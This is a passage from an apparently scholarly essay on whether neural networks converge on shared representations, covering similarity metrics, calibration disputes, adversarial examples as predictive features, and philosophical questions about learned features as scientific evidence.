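The argument requires each type of observation to correspond to exactly one type of event, so the camera and the diary must partition events in the same way. If the diarist writes "storm" for both thunder and lightning, no learner can recover the PMI between thunder and lightning from the diary. Huh and colleagues accept that real pictures and words don't match so neatly. They doubt that words can fully describe a solar eclipse, or that a picture can express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information shared by two kinds of data,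 together with the networks' capacity, limits how far the representations can converge. Somebody also has to decide how close in time two events must be to count as occurring together. So even in the ideal world, the table of similarities is objective only relative to a partition of events and a time scale.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a statistical model of reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on one. This is a fair criticism of the slogan. The mathematical argument avoids the problem, because two representations can share a table of similarities, but it applies only to the idealised world.

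### Similarity that arises by chance

Large networks can get high similarity scores even if their representations are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two causes. One is width, the number of entries in a vector. Take two independent sets of n random vectors, with d_A and d_B entries, each of variance 1. One would expect the covariances between the sets to be close to zero, but the sum of their squares is on average

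d_A d_B / (n − 1).

As a result, the CKA of unrelated representations grows roughly in proportion to d/n. This effect could be large in experiments like those of Huh and colleagues, where the networks had up to eight vector entries for every test input.

The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model to compare with which layer of a vision model, so researchers usually try every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

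Neighbour overlap is much less sensitive to width. For unrelated representations, its average is k/(n − 1) at any width, where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the average is about 0.01.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the right pictures, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search over layers. After many shuffles they find a threshold τ that chance scores exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. If s is the score for the correct pairs, the calibrated score is

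(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, for example, becomes 0.25.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that concentrates on small distances showed no agreement after calibration. More capable networks therefore seem to match more closely in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

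They describe this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, and it leaves the original evidence mostly intact, since that evidence was about neighbours. But it weakens the inference from shared neighbours to a shared model of reality. Networks A and B in the table above share all their nearest neighbours, yet one places animals closer to vehicles and the other places them closer to fruit.

### What happens with more pictures

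The nearest neighbours depend on the test data. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a red sports car may be the only other car. A vision model and a language model would then give the same match for lack of alternatives. Among a million pictures, the vision model's closest match might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption that names the same make.

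Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection from which the models could pick neighbours.

| Neighbours compared | Overlap with 1,024 items | Overlap with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

With 15 million items, the scores are still far above chance, but the two models agree on fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1 per cent of the collection. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. The test can therefore detect fine agreement, which is missing between the vision and language models.

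Missing detail in the captions could explain this, so Koepke and colleagues used a language model to help write longer captions for a standard set of labelled photographs. Agreement improved as the captions grew to about 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. With 500-word captions, the vision and language models still agreed on the ranking of distances only 51 to 58 per cent as well as two vision models did. Language models agreed closely with each other about the order of items within a category, so each kind of model had its own consistent fine structure.

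Koepke and colleagues compare this to Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an *Umwelt*, the world as one species perceives it. In the same wood, a tick perceives differences in heat and a bat perceives echoes. On this reading, a network's broad categories don't depend much on whether it learned from pictures or text, while its finer distinctions do depend on that choice but are objective once it is fixed.

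Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the trend that Huh and colleagues reported. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, models that scored higher no longer had more overlap with the vision model DINOv2. On two tests of ordinary language prediction, the trend partly continued. All these comparisons used the same vision model, however, and improving the language and vision models together might give a different result.

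### Spanning trees

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. If the trend holds for one and not the other, either difference could be responsible. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two differences with a measure that is global but ignores distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each network, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and calculates the share of links that the two trees have in common.

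Across the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap rose with model size, even after calibration. You and colleagues then reduced the credit for a shared link if its length differed between the networks, and the trend flattened as they made this requirement stricter. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, globally as well as locally, but much less on distances. The flattening of the trend is better evidence for this than the drop in the scores, because a strict enough requirement would lower almost any score. At one of their middle settings, a 1 per cent mismatch in length already removes about 63 per cent of the credit for a link.

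But a spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so tree overlap partly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap. For the six words, both trees contain cat–dog, car–bus and apple–pear. Network A joins these pairs with dog–car and bus–apple, and network B with dog–apple and pear–car. The trees share three of their five links, although they disagree on both links between pairs, which are the ones that show the global structure. You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.968 between tree overlap and neighbour overlap. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, examined the shared links in a similar set of models and found that about 88 per cent joined nearest neighbours. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this agreement grows with size.

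### Criteria of different strength

Shi and colleagues think much of the dispute arises because the studies apply different criteria. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. Two networks with exactly the same distances also have the same distances up to scale, which a CKA of 1 requires. If their distances match up to scale, the distances are also in the same order, and networks with the same order have the same neighbours for every k and the same spanning tree.

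None of these steps works in reverse. For example, if four inputs are at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one network and at 0, 1, 3 and 100 in another, the six distances between them come in the same order in both. The neighbours and the spanning tree therefore match exactly, but the CKA is 0.86. Two networks can also share all the neighbours for some k but have different trees, or share the tree but have different neighbours. Some criteria are finer than others and some are incomparable, as with the partitions of a die's faces, and Shi and colleagues call the whole arrangement a lattice.

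Taken literally, the Platonic hypothesis is at the top of this lattice, since its idealised learners agree on every distance. The evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom. The number of inputs also affects what a criterion tests, because ten neighbours out of a million cover a much smaller region than ten out of a thousand. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that a change of scale at least partly explains the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found. Koepke and colleagues also say that larger collections probe finer structure, so the two groups largely agree on this point. In Shi and colleagues' tests, overlap fell much faster between vision and language models than between two vision models, and hardly at all between language models that differed only in their random seed. A change of scale alone wouldn't explain those differences.

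The sharper disagreement is with Gröger and colleagues about calibration. After random shuffling, the average CKA of two layers depends on their effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which their vectors vary. The layers with the largest effective dimension therefore tend to set the threshold for the highest score over all layers, and these may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small language model has a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one has a raw score of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.35. The calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.15, so the larger model scores higher before calibration but lower after it.

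Something like this happened in real models. Shi and colleagues scored how similarity changes as the language model gets larger, from −1 if it always falls to 1 if it always rises.

| Family of language models | CKA trend before calibration | CKA trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the raw score rose faster than the threshold, so the trend remained after calibration. When Shi and colleagues calibrated the score for a single layer chosen in advance, instead of the maximum over layers, the trend kept the same direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, because the calibration method could have removed the trend.

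This doesn't show that global convergence is real. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families each had only three sizes, so even a perfect ordering would occur by chance at least one time in six. Depth, width and size also increase together in these families. The trends also depend on whether extreme values in the vectors are clipped before comparison, as Huh and colleagues do. Without clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Neighbour overlap is therefore robust to calibration but still depends on the researcher's choice to clip.

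### Choices in training

Shi and colleagues also studied which criteria two separately trained networks will reliably meet. Their simplest case is a linear autoencoder, in which one matrix compresses the data and another rebuilds it. The second matrix can undo a change to the representation, as with the psychologists' rotated abilities, but here the change can also stretch distances. Something in the training procedure therefore has to determine which version a run produces.

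Without a penalty on the weights, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely when compared by neighbours, distances or CKA, with any finite number of examples. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, agreement on all three measures became reliable from 4,096 examples. Given enough data, runs agreed on the space the representation occupied with or without the penalty. The data therefore determined the space, but whether distances within it were reproducible depended on the engineer's choice of penalty. This simple case exaggerates the problem for practical networks. Image networks trained on 250,000 pictures agreed on neighbours across runs even without weight decay, which Shi and colleagues had not predicted.

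The training objective also affects the distances between representations. In an artificial setting, after about 17 billion examples, 94 of 96 pairs of contrastive learners with different objectives gave the same order for all distances among eight test inputs. The distances remained different even with far more data, because each objective bends the same underlying distances in its own way. This bending is a poor explanation for why pretrained networks share neighbours but not distances. In the typical pair of vision and language models, bending beyond simple stretching and shifting accounted for at most about 0.1% of the difference. The order of distances also differs between those models.

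### A common world or common human records

The argument that networks converge because they represent a common world is that networks trained on different data have little else that could make them agree. The best example in Huh and colleagues' paper is colour. They built a map that places colours close together if they often appear together in photographs, and compared it with maps from language models, which had learned about colours only from text. Both kinds of map roughly matched the arrangement of colours in human perception, with similar shades next to each other. Huh and colleagues also point to similarities between activity in image networks and in the brain, which is made of biological neurons and didn't learn from the internet.

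Critics of the hypothesis attribute the convergence to the human data, human instruments and learning biases that the networks share. People write about colours as they see them, and cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of colour receptor. If human eyes were different, photographs and books might share a different map of colour. Captions show the human influence even more clearly, since a person looked at each picture and described what seemed important. The pictures also mostly show objects of a size that people can see and handle, in places where people go.

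The peculiarities of each data source should matter less if a network learns from satellite images, medical scans and protein structures as well as holiday photographs, and a defender could reply that broader data would remove these effects. Such a collection would be much more varied, but it would still not be a neutral sample of the world. People chose the resolution of the satellites and the categories of the medical scans, and X-ray crystallography reveals only some properties of a protein.

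Networks can also agree because they share learning biases. Most of these networks are transformers, and engineers train them by similar methods. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, two image networks both favoured colour over shape, although nothing in the labels required it. Huh and colleagues themselves list related worries, including researchers' preference for systems that resemble people and the influence of available hardware on which designs succeed. Agreement that comes from a shared bias is what Wimsatt called illusory robustness.

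The common-world and shared-records explanations are partly compatible, because human records contain a great deal of information about the world. Photographs of lightning go with descriptions of thunder because lightning causes thunder, whoever took the photographs. But the explanations differ about a learner with other senses and interests. The common-world explanation predicts that it would arrive at much the same representation, while the shared-records explanation predicts that it might not.

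The results so far fit a mixture of the two explanations. DINOv2 learned from pictures without captions, so its broad categories can't have come from captions, yet they resemble those of language models. The fine structure depends on the type of data, as one would expect from the shared-records explanation. But people chose DINOv2's training pictures, so even the broad categories are not independent of human selection.

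Natural latents would support the common-world view more firmly, but only for networks and data that meet the theorem's conditions. None of these similarity scores tests whether those conditions hold.

### What the shared representation is about

Even perfect agreement between networks would not settle what their representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026) make this objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs whenever an animal sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The natural reading is that the pattern represents dogs and the animal has mistaken the horse for one. But the pattern correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", and on that reading the animal made no mistake. Correlation alone doesn't tell us which reading is right, or whether the pattern is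 about the dog, the light the dog reflects or the image on the retina.

Two networks could have the same pattern and confuse the same horses with dogs. Their similarity score would be perfect, but it would be just as hard to determine what the pattern represents as it was for one network.

Some accounts hold that what a pattern represents depends on its function. On Ruth Millikan's account, a state represents what it evolved to indicate. That account has trouble with a creature that lacks the right history, such as Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that a lightning strike creates by accident. It also seems to exclude neural networks. Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning and feedback too, so a trained network's states could represent things. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how the rest of a network uses a pattern and how the pattern contributes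 to success or failure at a task.

This objection is strong against the claim that networks recover the structure of reality. It is weaker against a more modest hypothesis that Landau and Keren also consider, that networks share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. It can be a fact that two networks partition their inputs in the same way, whether or not anyone can say what each group stands for, but calling one of those groups "dog" requires the further evidence.

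### Experiments that could separate the explanations

To find out why networks agree, researchers would have to change one shared influence at a time. The explanations predict different results, at least in their simplest forms.

| What the experimenter changes | If a common world explains the agreement | If shared human records explain it | If shared learning biases explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
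| sensors unlike human senses, and no captions | agreement remains | agreement falls | agreement remains |
| very different learning methods | agreement remains | agreement remains | agreement falls |
| training in worlds with unrelated regularities | agreement falls | agreement falls | agreement remains |

For the first experiment, one could put a sonar and a heat camera on the same robot, train a separate network on each sensor's data, and compare how the networks represent the same moments. The data would contain no human descriptions, though someone would still have chosen the sensors and the robot's route. The representations might differ only because sound and heat carry different information, so one would need to estimate how much information the sensors share. The third experiment is easiest in simulation, where a researcher can change which things occur together and test all the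 networks on the same inputs.

Koepke and colleagues compared language models with a network trained on sound recordings. The overlap changed with the size of the collection in a similar way to the overlap for pictures, but stronger language models did not agree better with the sound network. People had written the descriptions of the sounds, and the descriptions were very short, which may have limited the agreement. Huh and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models trained on text also captured statistical relations in other areas, including protein folding. Protein sequences are further from human description than captions are, because people don't write them. But success at a new task doesn't show that a text model and a protein model have the same neighbours or distances.

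*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines networks that learn to predict how an environment will change. They can learn this without captions, which removes one human influence. The paper proposes that all sufficiently capable models of the same environment will converge, because accurate prediction pushes them towards the same hidden structure. Its experiments provide some support for this but also show limits that depend on the architecture. The environment therefore explains at most some of the agreement, and the learner's design still affects the representation when the environment is the same.

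## What scientists may infer from learned features

A network might learn to diagnose a disease from brain scans using a feature that no doctor recognises. A hospital might be satisfied if the diagnoses are right, but a scientist would want to know whether the feature comes from the disease, the scanner or the way the hospital selected its patients. Photographs are a good test case because image networks use features that people can't see.

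### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. The network may classify a photograph of a dog as a cat after a change too faint for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the network is often responding to something that does help to distinguish cats from dogs, although many researchers had treated such errors as malfunctions.

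They started with ordinary photographs and a network trained on them. For each photograph, they picked a new label, made tiny changes that pushed the network towards that label, and stored the altered photograph under the new label. To a person, the new collection would seem full of mistakes, with dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs. They then trained a second network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

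CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing gets 10 per cent right, while a normally trained network gets 95.3 per cent. When the new labels were random, the second network got 63.3 per cent. The labels were unrelated to what the training pictures visibly showed, so the network must have learned from the faint changes, and what it learned must also occur in ordinary photographs. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label. All dogs might be labelled as frogs, for example. A network that relied on visible features would call every dog a frog and get nothing right, but the second network still got 43.7 per cent.

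Ilyas and colleagues define these hidden features by what small changes do to them. Let the label y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature f is useful if

E[y f(x)] > 0,

so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is also non-robust if small changes can remove this advantage, which means that

E[min y f(x + δ)] < 0,

where the minimum runs over all the changes δ that count as small. This has nothing to do with robustness in Wimsatt's sense, so "fragile" is a clearer word.

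A feature can be both useful and fragile. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel is on average 0.02 units brighter than normal in pictures of dogs and 0.02 units darker in pictures of cats. Each pixel also varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A guess based on a single pixel is right only 50.8 per cent of the time. The average of all the pixels has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a guess based on it is right 97.7 per cent of the time. But shifting every pixel by 0.04 units in the wrong direction, which is tiny compared with the random variation, reduces the accuracy to 2.3 per cent.

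The difference in brightness is a real property of these pictures, even though it is fragile. But which features count as fragile depends on which changes count as small. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between a standard of robustness that people specify and the geometry of the data.

Later work limits what the experiment proves. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some adversarial examples don't use predictive features. It calls them adversarial bugs, because they exploit weaknesses in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that fragile features were much less useful to networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture, than to networks trained on labels in the ordinary way. Fragile features can therefore predict labels in ordinary photographs without being robust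 in Wimsatt's sense.

### Artefacts and patterns that people can't see

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner (2020) considers what it would mean if networks detected features that are "predictively useful, though inscrutable to humans". These features could be real patterns that our senses miss, or artefacts of how networks process images. They are real patterns by Dennett's test, because they help to compress the labels, but the test doesn't establish what they are patterns in.

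One early explanation of adversarial attacks was that networks are too sensitive to fine detail. If so, removing noise from a picture or rotating it should defeat the attack. Buckner notes that this worked against some attacks, especially the early ones, but that researchers then found others that survive it. Some of these add an apparently meaningless patch to a normal picture, and others use an image that looks like nonsense.

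An artefact can still carry information. The bright spots of a lens flare, for example, come from light bouncing inside a camera. An astronomer who mistook them for stars would be wrong, but somebody who understands lenses could use them to work out where the sun was. Calling a feature an artefact is therefore a claim about its cause, and it leaves open whether the feature is useful.

To find out what a learned feature responds to, researchers have to change the conditions. Suppose most of the dog pictures in a collection came from a website that compresses its files heavily. A network could learn to recognise dogs by traces of compression. It would still do well on other pictures from the same sources, including any held back for testing, so those results would not reveal the problem. Testing it on new photographs of dogs and cats, all saved in the same format, would show whether the feature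 had anything to do with dogs.

The longer version of Buckner's argument, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects the problem to Goodman's puzzle about which past patterns to extend. People usually favour patterns they can describe in familiar words, but the lack of such a description is a weak reason to reject a feature that has kept working under new conditions.

### When many features predict equally well

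Some scientists use only a network's answers, while others extract its features and treat them as possible discoveries. In *Who Makes the Choice?*, Yao and Hagar (2023) worry about the second practice and distinguish mathematical, diagnostic and real-world features. On a natural reading, a mathematical feature is a quantity in the network's calculations, a diagnostic feature helps tell cases apart, and a real-world feature is a property of the thing under study. In the brain-scan example, these might be a number in the network's last layer, a faint texture that is more common in patients' scans, and a thinning of the cortex.

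Yao and Hagar argue that scientists have many such features to choose from and use background assumptions to justify their choice. In a new field, where those assumptions have little support, the justification doesn't show that the chosen features are real. Yao and Hagar conclude that scientists exploring such a field should not treat learned features as "full-fledged evidence". They recommend using the features to refine existing descriptions and methods and to suggest further research. They also want scientists to be open about how they chose a feature and to let several choices coexist.

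How strongly non-uniqueness supports this conclusion depends on what the feature is meant to show. A test on enough new patients can establish that a feature predicts the disease in patients like those already studied, even if many other features predict it equally well. Accuracy also limits how often those features can disagree. If two features each give the right diagnosis for 90 per cent of patients, they can disagree about at most 20 per cent, because at least one is wrong whenever they disagree. At 99 per cent accuracy, they can disagree about at most 2 per cent.

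Features that agree on patients from one source may disagree on patients from another. Suppose one feature measures the thickness of the cortex and another measures blur, because patients with the disease tend to move in the scanner. The two could agree almost perfectly at one hospital but give very different results at another that holds every patient's head still. If scientists claim that the feature is part of the disease, non-uniqueness is a serious problem until a test distinguishes the two.

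Learned features can still be evidence when scientists cannot tell which of them is the right one. Suppose that ten features predict equally well, that exactly one of them belongs to the disease process, and that nothing favours any of the ten. A scientist who picks one has a one in ten chance of being right. But if there were thousands of possibilities before, the network has made the search much shorter. Yao and Hagar are right that this falls short of a discovery, although their term "full-fledged" allows for weaker evidence that is still useful.

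Mature sciences also have more than one way to describe the same system, and this is often harmless. Physicists can describe an ideal gas by its pressure and volume or by its temperature and entropy, for example, but they know how to translate between the two descriptions and don't doubt that temperature is real. But scientists who extract features in a new field often don't know whether two features are descriptions of the same thing or different things that happen to occur together.

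### How much theory goes into a learned feature

Philosophers call observations and models theory-laden if they depend on a scientific theory. If a network's features already contain a biologist's assumptions, those features support the assumptions less than they appear to. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, describe a dispute over how often this happens. Wolfgang Pietsch holds that scientists need theory to frame a problem and choose relevant variables, but that the learning method then assumes nothing about how the variables are related. Domenico Napoletani and colleagues go further and claim that scientists build the model without using any prior understanding of the phenomenon. Hansen and Quinon reply that every stage requires expert knowledge, but Termine and colleagues object that this reply doesn't separate expertise in a subject such as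 biology from expertise in engineering.

Termine and colleagues compare machine learning with a standard model of epidemics. It divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and removed by recovery or death (R):

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI.

In the SIR model of an epidemic, modellers estimate the infection rate β and the recovery rate γ from data, but they base the form of the equations on theory. For example, no term moves anybody back into S, the susceptible group, because the modellers assume that infection leaves people immune.

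Building a network doesn't require any such assumption about the subject. Engineers can use the same measure of error to predict cancer risk and income, and the same type of network to tell pictures of cats from dogs or moles from melanomas. Termine and colleagues call these steps theory-indifferent, meaning that engineers can carry them out without theory, though the steps may sometimes involve it. Older programs for diagnosing psychiatric disorders from brain scans used features such as cortical thickness, which researchers chose because they already knew it was relevant. Newer networks learn their features from the pixels.

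Theory can still enter through the data. Termine and colleagues cite work by Sabina Leonelli showing that curators of biological databases classify data in the terms biologists use for the phenomena they study. A network trained on such a database inherits some of this theory, even if its engineers know no biology. Termine and colleagues call this theory-infection.

Theory also matters when scientists use the model. In 2011, Emidio Capriotti and Russ Altman built a classifier that used 51 input values to separate mutations that cause cancer from harmless ones. They also compared the two groups of mutations with a standard catalogue of biological processes. Terms such as "growth" and "kinase activity" scored highly for the cancer-causing mutations, which made sense because experiments had already linked these processes to cancer. Termine and colleagues call this theory-aid, and say that it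 makes a model intelligible to biologists without showing that the model is reliable. Theory-aid is also poorly suited to finding anything new, since a process missing from the catalogue can't score highly, whether it is an artefact or a discovery.

A network that uses no biological theory still isn't neutral. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, applies the same small filters to every part of a picture, which is an assumption about images, though not about skin. So although Termine and colleagues make a good case that engineers often need no theory of the subject, features learned without one still depend on the network's inductive bias.

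Neuroscientists used to predict brain activity during story reading from features they had chosen, such as each word's length and grammatical category. Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, report that the activations of language networks now predict it more accurately. Supporters of the new method argue that the brain need not work with categories that people have words for.

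Critics answer that predicting something doesn't amount to explaining it. In a comparison that Styger and colleagues cite, the digits on a digital clock perfectly predict the hands of an analogue one but explain nothing about its gears. The clocks agree because both track the time, so their agreement does reveal something they share. Similarly, a network's features could show what information a brain region carries without showing how the region processes it. Styger and colleagues also point out that scientists still choose the stimuli, the training data, the architecture and which of the network's outputs to compare with the brain.

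### Evidence and values

Some philosophers think that if neither the data nor the theory determines what a network learns, social and political values must fill the gap. Gabbrielle Johnson has argued that learning algorithms are value-laden for this reason. Sterkenburg objects that factual beliefs can also fill the gap. For example, a chemist who believes that every crystalline substance has one characteristic form can infer the form of all samples of a salt from a single sample. A sceptic may say that this belief has no ultimate justification, but values don't supply one either.

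Sterkenburg examines how far epistemic reasons, meaning reasons that concern what is true or accurate, can settle the design of a model. The example is an early network for reading handwritten digits, which Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989. They had epistemic reasons for basing the design on beliefs about shapes, such as that a detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful elsewhere. But they trained the network to minimise the squared error of its outputs instead of the number of mistakes, because the training method needs a measure that changes smoothly. They also had to choose the initial weights. The aim of accuracy left other options open in both cases, and they chose partly for convenience.

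Sterkenburg leaves open whether practical reasons like these belong with social and ethical values. Values play a more obvious part when people decide whether a model is good enough. In Johnson's example, a program that detects human shapes can be allowed more mistakes if it switches on an office light than if it steers a car. Similarly, a laboratory might reasonably spend a month studying a feature that has a one in ten chance of being part of a disease, but a doctor should not operate on the same odds, because a mistaken operation could do far more harm than a month of fruitless study.

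### When a network represents its subject

Philosophers often tie scientific representation to using one thing to reason about another. An engineer can find the weak point of a bridge by studying a scale model, because each beam in the model stands for a beam in the bridge. Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that a generic network, applied to a problem with little regard for the subject, doesn't work this way. Scientists read off its predictions without assigning a meaning to its weights or reasoning about its parts.

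Emily Sullivan has defended the opposite view, that networks represent their targets much as highly simplified models do. Kieval replies that people who use simplified models still decide what each part stands for. Kieval thinks linear probes and swapped activations don't remove the difficulty, because they mainly explain the network. Showing that a network uses information about the cortex doesn't by itself give scientists a model of the cortex that they can reason with.

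Kieval thinks that a network has a better claim to represent its subject if scientists build their knowledge of the subject into its architecture. The main example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers built in the triangle inequality, according to which the distance between two amino acids can't exceed the sum of their distances to a third:

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C).

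Kieval calls such constraints indirect characterisation. They give scientists some reason to expect that the learned representation follows the structure of real proteins, even if nobody can say what its parts mean.

Some constraints give more support than others. The triangle inequality rules out distances of 3, 4 and 8 between three amino acids, but it allows 3, 4 and 6 whether or not the protein has that shape. A constraint can also be wrong. Ancient astronomers believed that heavenly motions were combinations of circles, and a network built on that belief would learn features made of circles. It might even predict the planets' motions well, so an architecture's fit with a theory gives only as much support as the theory warrants. Kieval accepts that the support is fallible and depends on local facts. The support seems strongest when the network also succeeds at something the constraint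 didn't guarantee.

In *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, Hogg and Villar (2024) see a deeper conflict between the two fields, claiming that in machine learning "only the data exist". Engineers judge a model by its predictions on held-out data and will replace a 23-layer network with a 42-layer one without asking what the layers represent. When a network fails on adversarial examples, engineers usually add altered examples to the training data rather than conclude that the network misrepresents the world.

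Physicists, by contrast, care most about what lies behind the data, such as forces, energies and the structure of space. Hogg and Villar point out that discovering the expansion of the universe was important because of what it revealed about the universe's age and development, although it also let astronomers predict the redshifts of new galaxies. They also say that Ptolemy's model of the planets predicted held-out data as well as Kepler's did, and that astronomers preferred Kepler's because it fitted other ideas of the time.

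This fairly describes how engineers usually judge their models, but there are exceptions. Research on identifiability is about latent variables, and Hogg and Villar acknowledge that work on interpretability could change the standard. Culcu found no realists in a review of five papers, but that doesn't settle how common these exceptions are. Culcu chose the five from 27, partly because a single researcher could follow them, and none was a study of identifiability.

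Hogg and Villar recommend machine learning for modelling nuisances, such as the quirks of an instrument, which scientists need to remove but not to understand. They also think it can suggest objects or materials to investigate, because a hypothesis can come from a process that nobody understands as long as an experiment can test it. They are more worried about using networks in place of physical simulations, which they argue amplifies confirmation bias. For instance, simulated galaxies follow the simulator's theory, so finding that theory's variables among the features of a network trained on them would be little evidence about real galaxies.
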